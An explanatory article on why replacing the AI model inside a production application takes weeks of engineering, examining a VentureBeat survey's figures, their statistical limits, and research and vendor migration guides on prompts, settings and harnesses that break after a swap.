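# The VentureBeat survey on how long it takes to replace an AI model in production

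## Replacing the model inside a working application

In an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced the AI model in a working application said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering (Marshall, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, 2026). The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes text as input and writes text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them, and other businesses build software that uses them. That software is a production system once customers or employees depend on it. A model swap means replacing the model in a production system while keeping the rest of the application.

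### The parts of a refund assistant

In an invented example, an online kitchenware shop receives several hundred refund requests a day. Its engineers have built an assistant that reads each request and decides whether to pay it, decline it or pass it to staff. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

The model that reads her message runs outside the shop's computers, so the assistant sends it a request over the internet through the provider's API (application programming interface) and receives a reply. The shop pays by the token, a small piece of text equal to about three quarters of a word, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. The model has no record of this customer or the shop's current rules, so the request must include both.

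The prompt is the written instructions and context in that request. The shop's prompt is two pages long. It describes the task and the tone, and includes lines that engineers added after particular mistakes, such as an instruction never to promise a delivery date. The refund rules are too long to include in full, so before the model answers, the application looks up the few passages about kitchen appliances and damage in transit and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this step retrieval.

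The model also has tools, which are functions in the shop's software for looking up an order, listing a customer's earlier refunds, and issuing a payment. The model cannot run these functions itself. To look up the kettle order, for example, it writes a structured request, and the shop's code runs the lookup and sends back the result. The harness is the code around the model that feeds it instructions and controls which tools it can call. The refund assistant's harness also keeps the conversation history, times out a request after thirty seconds, and blocks any payment above 200 euros until a person has approved it. The assistant counts as an agent because the model takes several steps and calls tools to finish its task.

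The decision must finally reach the payment system, which is ordinary software and cannot interpret free-form text. The prompt therefore specifies a fixed format with three fields: the decision, the amount and a short explanation for the customer. A small program, the parser, reads these fields. If the model writes a friendly sentence where the decision should be, the parser cannot read the decision and no refund goes out.

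The engineers also keep an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test cases for scoring the assistant's output. It contains 400 old requests and the decisions that experienced staff made on them. After each change to the assistant, the engineers run all 400 requests and count how many of its decisions still match the staff's.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system like this, a question-answering product at the software company Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. The product gives the model source texts and a prompt to answer only from them. The model must reply in XML, a structured text format, and flag questions it cannot answer. The team checks the product against several test sets.

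### Why the swap looks like a one-line change

The name of the model is a setting in the request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* shows the edit for a customer moving up from the previous version:

```
model = "claude-fable-5-1"  # Before
model = "claude-fable-5-2"  # After
```

Many applications keep that line in their own source code. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found it there in 94% of the sampled open-source applications that moved off a retired model. A company with dozens of applications may prefer a gateway, which is software that passes all model requests from its applications to the model providers. The refund assistant then requests a name such as "refund-model", and one entry in the gateway's configuration matches that name to a provider's model. When an engineer edits the entry, the assistant's next request goes to the new model. Gateways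 often include a router, which is software that chooses the model for each request.

After such an edit the application may well run, and the first few answers may look fine. Anthropic's guide to moving from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 describes the move as "mostly drop-in", but it lists four changes that can break a customer's code, even though these are neighbouring versions from one provider. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* instructs coding agents that carry out the upgrade: "Do not perform a blind model-string replacement."

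### The parts that fit the old model

The shop's engineers developed their prompt, parser and harness by trial and error, running the assistant on the same model each time and fixing what went wrong. Their fixes therefore suit that model's behavior and the options its provider supported at the time.

Some mismatches stop the application outright. Suppose the harness forces the model to call the order lookup first, so that it never decides a case without seeing the order. Claude Fable 5 accepts a forced tool call, but Anthropic made Fable 5.2 return an error. A gateway does not remove the problem. LiteLLM, a gateway product, translates OpenAI's version of the setting into Anthropic's, but Fable 5.1 has the same restriction and rejects the result, according to a warning in LiteLLM's documentation.

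The parser can break too. Some code treats the first block of the reply as the answer, which works on Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched off. On Fable 5.2, customers cannot switch reasoning off, and the reasoning blocks come first, so the same code picks up the wrong text. Fable 5.2 also rejects a request by default if the harness rewrites the model's instructions mid-conversation, perhaps to insert a new delivery status, and then sends the model's earlier reasoning back with them. Similarly, OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra, supports tool calls only through an interface named Responses, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, so engineers who built an assistant on the older Chat Completions interface have to rewrite its requests.

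Errors of this kind show up in tests that exercise the affected code. A change that alters the answers while every request still succeeds is harder to catch. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions, and it tends to use lists, tables and other formatting. People might welcome both in a chat window, but in the refund assistant, a clarifying question would go to a parser that expects a decision.

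Rules added to correct an old model can also cause problems in a new one. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instruction files written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for the new one and can make its output worse. The shop's two pages of accumulated rules may have this problem. *Prompt Migration* (2025) therefore treats the prompt as something engineers revise when either the application or the model changes.

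Differences in default settings cause problems that are harder to notice. Current models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and a request that leaves it out gets the provider's default. That default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results". OpenAI describes a larger change, since several of its earlier models commonly defaulted to no reasoning and GPT-5.6 defaults to medium. Time limits can cause problems too. According to Anthropic, a single hard request to Claude Fable 5 can run for many minutes at the higher settings. A harness that times out after thirty seconds would log a failure while the model was still working.

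Engineers find such differences mainly by running the evaluation set. A case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is called a regression, and if there are too many, the company can return to the old model, which is called a rollback. But if the engineers had collected the test cases mostly from the old model's mistakes, the set would cover that model's weak spots thoroughly and might miss the new one's. Some tests may also check the exact wording of an answer, and those fail after a swap even if the new answer is good.

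How closely all this ties an application to one model varies widely. The shop's order database and refund rules stay as they are. At Verint, Casey and colleagues ruled out two candidate replacements because they could not follow the XML format consistently. But the prompt Verint had developed for its old model, Claude 3 Haiku, carried over well to one of the models the team selected, and none of the rewritten versions they tried on that model was clearly better.

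A fine-tuned model is harder to replace. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own examples, here perhaps several thousand past refund decisions. That training doesn't carry over to another model, so the shop would have to repeat it on the replacement, which may not be possible with the same provider. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of its models together with the base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning service will be unable to start new training jobs.

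### Why companies swap models

One reason to switch models is quality. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, costs twice as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. A million input tokens cost 8 dollars instead of 4, and a million output tokens cost 40 dollars instead of 20. Moving from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 makes sense only if a company expects better answers, or answers that take far fewer tokens. For the shop, better answers might mean that staff review fewer disputed cases.

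Cost, however, can be a reason to switch models. According to Wheatley's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (2026), Microsoft was reportedly replacing those companies' models with its own in July 2026 to save money. The change was still small. Citing Bloomberg, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026) that it involved tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, and that Microsoft had not commented.

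The remaining common reason is retirement, when a provider withdraws a model and requests to it fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own API on 30 November 2026 and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. Requests for the old model there now return a "not found" error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A company that replaces a model to improve quality or cut costs can go back to the old one if the results disappoint, but after a retirement the old model is usually no longer available.

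A single replacement can have several of these motives. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku because the model was nearing retirement, and the main replacement it chose was also cheaper and faster. Casey and colleagues mention other reasons, including poor results in a new language and expansion into a region where the old model is unavailable.

### Routing and personal choice

A model swap replaces one model with another, while routing keeps several models in service and sends each request to one of them. The shop could send simple returns to a cheap model and disputes to an expensive one without any code changes. At a VentureBeat event that Marshall covers, an Adobe executive said the company's marketing agent combines models within a single job, using a cheaper model to select the relevant context before a larger one receives the prompt.

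Routing and swapping overlap when engineers add a new model to a router's list, because they have to check it against the prompt, the tools and the parser just as they would in a swap, at least for the kinds of request it will receive. Tetrate, which sells routing software, offers an automatic mode that picks the model for each request. Its co-founder Varun Talwar said at the same event that customers try this mode with one team first, and extend it to everyone only once they have seen lower bills and no loss of quality. Microsoft's change in Excel and Outlook also resembles both routing and a swap, because it moved only some of the requests.

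An employee can also change models in under a minute by closing ChatGPT and opening Claude. She reads the answer herself and rephrases her question if the answer is poor, and no parser or payment system depends on the result. The same goes for finished products that offer a menu of models. When GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant Copilot would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5, it suggested Claude Sonnet 5 as the alternative. Programmers using Copilot only had to pick another model from the menu, since GitHub was responsible for making the new model work inside Copilot.

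Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform infrastructure engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said at the VentureBeat event that he would personally let a small model finish a task that a larger one had started if it were an open-source coding challenge. In a production system, he would "probably stick to the existing model".

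## What VentureBeat asked, what it found and how reliable the figures are

### The October questions

VentureBeat runs five monthly surveys under the name VB Pulse, each about one part of what companies need to use AI. The questions about model swaps are in the survey on agentic orchestration, the coordination of agents that work in several steps. The figures Marshall published on 12 November 2026 come from the October round, or "wave", which closed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

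The respondents work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat asked them whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the previous 12 months without changing the surrounding application. Those who said yes also reported how much engineering the swap took beyond changing the model itself, and how the new model performed compared with the old one.

The condition about the surrounding application narrows the question. The kitchenware shop's engineer would say yes if the shop changed the model in its refund assistant and kept the rest. She would say no if the shop scrapped the assistant and built a new one on a different model, even though a rebuild probably takes more work than a swap. She would also say no if her team spent three weeks testing a new model on the evaluation set, disliked the results and never released it to customers. The October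 figures leave out a lot of work in both cases, so on this point the survey may make changing models look easier than it is.

### How much work the swaps took

Of all respondents, 47% said their company had swapped a model. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. That 70% includes 36% who said it took more than a month, which leaves 34% whose swaps took between a few weeks and a month.

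At the other end, 13% reported a nearly effortless swap, little more than editing a setting. The remaining 17% fit none of these descriptions. Most of them presumably needed between several days and two weeks, though some may have given no estimate.

Multiplying each share by 0.47 turns it into a share of all respondents:

| Extra engineering work | Share of respondents whose companies swapped a model | Share of all respondents |
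|---|---|---|
| More than a month | 36% | 17% |
| A few weeks to a month | 34% (derived) | 16% |
| Less than a few weeks but more than almost none, or no estimate | 17% (derived) | 8% |
| Almost none | 13% | 6% |
| No swap reported | – | 53% |

VentureBeat rounds its percentages, so the derived figures could be off by a point or so.

So about 33% of all respondents reported a swap that took a few weeks or more. The 70% figure is more useful to an engineer about to replace a model, because it describes companies that have done it. The 33% better shows how common swaps of that length were over a year among all respondents. More than half of respondents reported no swap, and some of those may not have known whether their company had made one.

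The article's headline, "For most companies, it takes weeks", is true of the sample only if "companies" means those that had swapped a model. In the summary attached to the page, the 70% is a share of "organizations", but VentureBeat counted respondents. If three people from one bank answered, the bank would count three times, and if they gave different swap times, the bank would appear in more than one row of the table.

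Marshall also writes that companies wanting to keep up with new models face those weeks of work "again and again". That may be true, but the survey answers can't establish it. They cover whether a swap happened within a year and how much work it took. A second swap may well be faster, because a team that had to build an evaluation set for the first already has one.

### What the 45% means

Of the respondents whose companies had swapped models, 55% said the new one performed as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the surrounding application, or that the company went back to the original model. Marshall adds these two answers together.

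The 45% can include successful swaps, so it is not a failure rate. Suppose the refund assistant's new model fails 30 test cases that the old one passed. The engineers spend two weeks revising the prompt and the parser, after which the assistant makes fewer mistakes than it ever did. Their swap succeeded, but performance dropped and they had to rework the application, so they would probably be counted in the 45%. Another team might do the same two weeks of work before launch, see no drop once customers are using the new model, and report that it performed as well as the old one. Only the rollbacks are failures in the ordinary sense, and their share could be anything from almost zero to almost 45%.

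The 55% is also less reliable than it looks, because a company may not notice that its new model performs worse. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers the August wave of another VB Pulse survey, on the reliability and evaluation of agents. Among respondents whose organizations test agents and other features built on language models before deployment, 61% said that at least one had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw in the previous year. Those failures did not necessarily follow a model swap. But if tests miss problems this often, some respondents who saw no drop in October may have used tests that could not detect one.

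Marshall gives the effort and performance results separately, so they do not show directly whether the slow swaps were also the ones that went badly. But if 70% needed a few weeks or more and only 45% reported a drop or a rollback, at least 25% spent those weeks and ended up with a model that performed as well as the old one or better. They may have needed that time to get a good result.

### What VentureBeat did not ask

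VentureBeat did not ask why companies had swapped models or whether the new model was cheaper. The reason could greatly affect the amount of work, because a company whose provider is about to retire the old model has to keep going until the new one works, while a company that only wanted a lower bill can give up if the swap proves difficult. Reported swap times would probably be longer in a sample with many forced swaps than in one with many optional ones, and the October figures do not show which kind of sample this was.

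VentureBeat also didn't ask which parts of the application engineers had reworked, so the results don't show whether a month was spent rewriting prompts or repeating a fine-tuning run.

VentureBeat also did not ask whether the companies used a gateway. This omission most limits what a reader can take from the article, which opens by contrasting gateways and routers that change the model in one line with swaps that take weeks or months. The October results can't show whether gateways reduce the work, because that would require comparing companies that have one with companies that do not. Marshall's interviews with engineers and executives, published alongside the figures, touch on these questions but are separate from the survey.

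### The margin of error

Marshall gives the October results as percentages, without the number of respondents they are based on. That number can be small in VB Pulse results. VentureBeat's September report, *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), prints the number of respondents under each chart. It found that 45% of the enterprises that rigorously track the return on their AI infrastructure have a figure that their finance team has reviewed, but that is only ten of 22 respondents.

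Earlier waves of the orchestration survey give some idea of its usual size. The June wave had 101 qualified respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, which an Arabic startup site reposted. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the next wave, apparently July's, covered 107 enterprises. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a larger August wave, in which VentureBeat received 221 responses and kept the 169 from organizations with at least 100 employees.

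Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the October wave had either 100 or 169 respondents. With 47% reporting a swap, the figures on effort and performance would then describe 47 or 79 people. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a share of 70% among 47 people, the interval is 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 47), or 70% plus or minus 13 percentage points. With 79 people, the margin is 10 points. If someone drew many random samples of the same size from one population and calculated this interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true share.

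| October result | Illustrative interval with 47 people | Illustrative interval with 79 people |
|---|---|---|
| 70%: a few weeks or more | 57% to 83% | 60% to 80% |
| 36%: more than a month | 22% to 50% | 25% to 47% |
| 45%: a drop and rework, or a rollback | 31% to 59% | 34% to 56% |

The 13% who reported almost no effort would be six people in the smaller case and ten in the larger one, so the figure would change a lot if a few people had answered differently.

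The word "most" is fairly unlikely to be wrong because of this kind of error. The interval around 70% would reach down to one half only if as few as about 20 respondents had reported a swap, which would mean a wave of about 43 people. The June, July and August waves were all more than twice that size. The other results are less certain. Swaps of more than a month could make up about a quarter to half of the total, and it is unclear from the survey whether drops or rollbacks are less common.

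The small numbers also weaken the comparison with September. Marshall reports no statistically significant change in the 45% share since the September wave, but only a large change would have been significant. If each wave had 47 respondents who had replaced a model, two shares near 45% would have to differ by about 20 points to pass the usual significance test, so September's share could have been 30% or 60% without the change being significant. With 79 in each wave, the difference would have to be about 16 points. The comparison also covers only how the new models performed, so it doesn't support the 70% figure.

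### How much results move between waves

These intervals assume a random sample, which VentureBeat does not have. In the reliability survey, Plumb describes the July and August respondents as "separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members".

The results for agent platforms show how far the answers can move as a result. In the orchestration wave that Plumb covered on 20 August, 70% of the enterprises used Microsoft's platform. Marshall's September article, the next on the same survey, counts 31 users of Microsoft's platform. It also reports that 75 of 168 enterprises used OpenAI's platform, and on that base Microsoft's share is 18%. OpenAI's share fell from 68% to 45%, and Anthropic's from 47% to 27%.

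Companies do not drop software fast enough to explain a 52-point fall in Microsoft's share in a month. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with samples of these sizes it would rarely produce a gap of much more than 10 points between two waves. Either a very different group answered, or VentureBeat changed the question or the way it selected respondents. VentureBeat acknowledges part of this. Marshall notes that the leading platform has changed from wave to wave along with the sample, and calls the August vendor figures a snapshot, "not a trend".

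Matching respondents by role does not necessarily solve the problem. In the reliability survey, final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. Over the same period, among respondents whose organizations deploy agents, the share whose organization allowed some production changes without human review, or was building towards that, fell from 75% to 56%. Plumb checked whether the extra decision-makers explained the fall and found that the share fell even more among decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. She takes this as a sign of "a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations". But the two waves surveyed separate groups, so the August decision-makers may have come from more cautious companies.

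Answers about model swaps may well vary less from wave to wave than answers about platforms. A wave that reaches many Microsoft customers will inflate Microsoft's share, but there is no obvious reason it would change how long a swap takes. The September comparison is consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it. It would be safer to treat plus or minus 13 points as the minimum uncertainty for a wave of 100 people, with any extra error as likely to lower the 70% as to raise it.

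### Who chose to answer

Self-selection would raise the 70% if people who had been through a painful swap were more likely to answer. That effect is probably small, because the swap questions were part of a broader survey about agents, and few people would have taken it just to complain about one migration. Selection could also lower the figure, because people who follow the AI trade press and fill in surveys about it may work at better-prepared companies, with good tests and experienced engineers.

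The subject of the survey is a more likely source of bias. People who build agents have more reason to take part in a survey about orchestration than people who maintain simpler tools, such as a document summarizer. An agent has tools, a harness and several steps that can go wrong after a swap, while a summarizer may have little more than a prompt. In a made-up example where 75% of agent swaps and 50% of simpler swaps take weeks, a sample with four agent swaps for every simpler one would give 70%, while a sample with equal numbers of each would give 62.5%.

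The tilt may be smaller than the survey's title suggests, because many of the systems that companies call agents are simple. In June, according to VentureBeat, 71% of enterprises said that a quarter or fewer of their deployed agents could complete multi-step work on their own. In the next wave, Plumb reports, only 35% said that between 1% and 25% of their systems had true multi-step orchestration, and 47% said that between 26% and 50% did. The questions may have differed a little, but this is another large change in a month, and it is unclear how many of the October swaps involved real agents.

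The sample also excludes companies with fewer than 100 employees, so the 70% is weak evidence about a start-up where one engineer can change the model, check the results and release it the same afternoon. Marshall said the August respondents leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. If October's did too, more of them may have lacked engineers experienced in such changes, which would make the 70% higher than it would be in a sample of software companies.

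Consultants could have a similar effect, because a company is more likely to hire one for a difficult swap than for an easy one. The September infrastructure survey included consultants who serve organizations with 100 or more employees. Marshall described the October respondents as people who work on AI "for" companies, which could include consultants too.

However, another selection effect likely makes the 70% figure too low an estimate of the share of companies that would need weeks if all of them had to change models. Companies that expect a swap to be hard may put it off, as Upwork's Sudhanshu Bist suggested he would in a production system, and the survey did not capture swaps that never happened.

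### One person's memory of a company's year

Each respondent answered for a whole company, but respondents seem to have differed in how closely they saw the work. Plumb describes the people in the earlier orchestration wave as "builders", among them software engineers, product managers and directors of data or AI. In August, 83 of the 169 respondents made the final decision on AI purchases, and another 55 recommended or influenced those purchases. An engineer who did the swap can estimate the hours fairly well, while a director may know only when the project started and finished.

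People in such jobs do not always know much about the models their company runs. VentureBeat reported that in the September infrastructure survey, 27% of the enterprises that answered were unsure or did not know which of their models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Such a respondent could easily miss a model swap that an engineer made with a small edit, but would probably hear about one that took a team six weeks.

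The 70% figure would be too high if some companies made easy swaps that their respondents never heard about. In the illustration with 100 respondents, 33 of the 47 who reported a swap said it took weeks. If ten of the other companies had made easy swaps without their respondents knowing, the correct figure would be 33 out of 57, or 58%, and the share of companies with a swap would rise from 47% to 57%.

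Memory skews the answers in the same direction. Over 12 months, people tend to remember difficult swaps better than routine ones, and a difficult swap from 14 months ago can feel recent enough to mention. The skew is greater when a company has made several swaps. Suppose an insurer changed the model in five applications during the year, four of them in a day each and the fifth in seven weeks. Its respondent would quite possibly describe the fifth, which would put the insurer among the 70% even though its other four swaps were easy. Even if respondents remembered perfectly, the share who report weeks of work could be much higher than the share of swaps that took weeks.

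Some errors would make the 70% too low. People forget small tasks spread over many days, such as correcting a prompt after each complaint, and may leave them out of their estimates. The 17% with no clear answer could also lower the figure. If five of the 47 people in the smaller illustration had said they did not know how long the swap took, the share among those who did know would be 33 out of 42, or 79%. Still, forgotten and unnoticed easy swaps seem the larger problem overall, because a swap that takes an hour leaves little to remember.

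### Weeks of work or weeks on the calendar

According to Marshall, the swaps took "a few weeks or more of engineering work". That could mean the amount of labor, with three weeks meaning as much work as one engineer does in three weeks full-time, or the time from the first change until the new model was running properly.

Calendar time and labor can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer at the kitchenware shop spends four days adapting the refund assistant to a new model. The shop then sends a tenth of its refund requests to the new version for two weeks to see whether customers complain, and waits another week for the finance department to approve the change. The swap takes almost four weeks but only four days of labor. If many respondents reported calendar time, the 70% greatly overstates how much engineering the swaps required.

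Calendar answers can also understate the labor. If five engineers work full time on a swap and finish in one week, they have done five weeks of work, but a respondent thinking of the calendar would say a week and fall outside the 70%. This is probably less common than waiting for tests and approvals, particularly at larger companies, so calendar answers would more often overstate the labor than understate it. They would still help a company facing a model's retirement date decide when to start. A manager working out the cost of a swap needs the labor, and multiplying "a few weeks" by an engineer's salary could give the wrong figure.

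"A few weeks" is also vague. One person might use it for two weeks and another only for three or more, so an engineer whose swap took ten working days could reasonably answer either way. The 36% who reported more than a month are easier to interpret because people largely agree on how long a month is, although some of them may also have counted days spent waiting.

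## Experiments on why a new model behaves differently in the same software

VentureBeat's respondents did not say which parts of their applications they had reworked. Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing one thing at a time. They move an unedited prompt to another model, or run one model in several harnesses, and count how many test results change. Model providers' migration guides also list the changes that make existing code fail.

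### Moving a prompt unchanged

Most of the prompt experiments begin with automatic prompt optimization, in which a program rewrites a prompt many times, scores each version on test cases and keeps the best. Like the kitchenware shop's two-page refund prompt, the result comes from trial and error on one model. The researchers then run the finished prompt on other models.

A prompt optimized for one model sometimes helps another too. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for solving chess puzzles between 49 pairs of models. Average accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit among 11 models on a test of whether one text follows from another. A prompt optimized for one model lowered the others'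 accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with their own starting prompts. Although this average loss was small, the prompt changed almost one answer in ten.

These comparisons test whether a prompt developed for one model improves another model's results over a plain prompt. A company replacing a model needs to know whether the new model, using the old prompt, does as well as the old model did. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) has figures for both questions. On a bracket-matching test, a model labelled Flash reached 91% with instructions optimized for it. The more capable Pro model scored 72.5% without those instructions and 80% with them. The instructions transferred successfully, but a company that replaced Flash with Pro and kept its prompt would have seen its success rate fall by 11 points.

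Some parts of a prompt seem to transfer to a new model more easily than others. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for untangling overlapping conversations in a group chat, then ran them on Gemma-4-12B. On Gemma, the rewritten task instructions still beat the starting prompt, apart from one version that the optimizer had left unchanged. Rewritten layouts for the chat text mostly did worse than the starting prompt, although they had consistently helped on Qwen. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of models, but it suggests that an engineer should check a prompt's formatting before its task instructions.

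Shortening a prompt can also tie it to one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut down the worked examples in prompts for six models and tried each shortened prompt on all six. Most still worked on other models. But with randomness turned off, the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models, perhaps because the cuts had removed text that only Qwen could do without. A company that trims its prompts to save tokens may have this problem the next time it changes models.

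The problem is older than the current models. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that prompt rankings on a small and a large model had a correlation of only 0.05. Later researchers named the effect "model drifting".

### How much automatic rewriting recovers

If the old prompt does badly on the new model, a program can rewrite it. The risk is that the program looks only at the new model's mistakes. To fix a case about a cracked kettle lid, it might delete the shop's rule against promising delivery dates, and so break something that worked. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) therefore treats the task as a search with a constraint:

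minimize *R*(*p*), where *p* must stay in *N*(*p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the prompt that engineers optimized for the old model, *R*(*p*) measures how badly the new model does with prompt *p*, and *N*(*p*₀) is the set of prompts that keep the parts of *p*₀ that worked. In practice the program collects feedback on both successes and errors, and uses the feedback on successes to protect existing instructions.

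*PMPO* (2025) allows a rough estimate of the gain from optimizing the prompt again. In its test, Navigate, a model must decide whether a series of walking directions leads back to the starting point. The table compares four models' accuracy with a prompt optimized on the much larger Qwen2.5-32B and with one optimized on each model itself.

| Model running the prompt | Prompt from Qwen2.5-32B | Prompt optimized on this model | Difference |
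|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 58.4% | 77.2% | +18.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 80.0% | −6.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% | 96.0% | +0.4 points |

The gain was large for one model and close to zero for two, and Llama did better with the borrowed prompt. *PMPO* concludes that prompts "consistently perform best on the originating model", but the Llama result contradicts that. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though generally less than they helped DeepSeek. In a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt.

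Verint's unchanged prompt also compared well with its rewritten versions. Casey and colleagues cite a study by Jahani and colleagues (2026), which found that adapting prompts can bring much of the benefit of a new model, but automatic rewriting does not yet do so reliably. It therefore makes sense for an engineer to run the old prompt on the new model first and keep it as a candidate throughout.

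### Settings that a new model rejects

Settings are easier to check than prompts, because providers publish the changes and a rejected request returns an error. One example is prefill, in which the application writes the first few characters of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The shop could use prefill to start every reply with the opening of its three-field format, which would prevent a friendly introduction. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists prefill among the requests that fail and recommends instructions in the prompt instead. Removing the prefill takes about a minute, but the engineers must then check that the model still starts its reply with the first field.

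A new model may also lack a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* notes that Fable 5 supports neither temperature nor a fixed token budget for reasoning. Many engineers set the temperature to zero to keep answers consistent between runs. Without that option, they may need to run each test case several times.

A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, describes similar errors in an earlier upgrade. It also describes a change that produced no error, in which Opus 4.7 stopped returning the text of its reasoning unless the application asked for it. Software that shows this text to a reviewer would display an empty box.

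Sometimes a feature is unavailable with the new model. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 calls it a "drop-in upgrade" from Opus 4.8, but lists two breaking changes and says that web fetch, a tool for reading web pages, is unavailable. An agent that depended on web fetch would need a substitute. Changing the model's name can also require changes to other settings. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, some agents have an advisor, a second model with its own setting. If such an agent moves to Fable 5.2, its advisor must also be from the 5.2 generation.

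Changes in the interface can also make a rollback harder. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from earlier Claude models, but those models cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1. If the shop switched back to Claude Opus 5 partway through a customer's conversation, Opus 5 could not use Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning.

A gateway can remove some of a model's restrictions. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, says that requests sent through it are exempt from Fable 5.1's restriction on returning earlier reasoning after an edit to the conversation. Other restrictions still apply behind a gateway, as LiteLLM's warning about forced tool calls showed, so engineers have to look up each one.

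### Longer replies, higher bills and time limits

A change in reply length can cause failures even when the model's reasoning is sound. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. With Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code solved 78.2% of 445 tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 79.3%, and OpenCode solved 70.1%. The gap was associated with replies that hit the output cap, the maximum length of a single reply. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue after such a cut. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same tasks, OpenCode was level with Claude Code and slightly ahead of mini-SWE-agent. A company running that DeepSeek model in OpenCode would have had little reason to notice the weakness until it switched to Qwen.

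The same text can also produce a different number of tokens in a new model. Each model has a tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the customer pays for. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Sonnet 5, the price per token is a third lower than for Sonnet 4.6, but the bill does not fall in proportion because the tokenizer is new. According to the forum post on Opus 4.7, that model's tokenizer produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. If Sonnet 5 also needed 1.35 times as many, the same request would cost 1.35 × 2/3 = 0.9 times as much, a saving of 10% instead of 33%. An output cap set for the old tokenizer could also cut off answers that used to fit.

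Models also differ in how much they write and reason before finishing a task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) tested the Chinese company Moonshot AI's K3 model on office work such as making spreadsheets and presentations. K3 scored far above its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but each task cost about ten times as much and took nearly an hour on average. K3's list prices per token are three to four times K2.6's, so it probably also used around three times as many tokens per task.

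A slower model can be rejected for its response time or exceed the harness's time limits. Verint rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it gave more correct answers than the old model, because its median response time on one test set was 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.19 for the old model. In a coding experiment reported in *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), the time limit stopped 81 runs, 22 of which had already produced a working fix. A harness that treats every timeout as a failure would discard such fixes. Raising the limit may take only a small edit, but an engineer first has to discover that the limit is the problem.

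### Tool calls and rules

An agent can break because the new model paces its tool calls differently. According to OpenRouter's notes, Fable 5.1 reports its progress less often than Fable 5 during a series of tool calls, and it may request fewer independent calls at once. For example, the old model might look up the kettle order and the customer's earlier refunds in one step, while the new one looks them up one after the other. The decision stays the same but takes longer. If the shop's staff follow the progress notes on a screen, they may think the assistant has frozen. OpenRouter recommends using the prompt to ask explicitly for regular progress updates and for independent calls to be made together.

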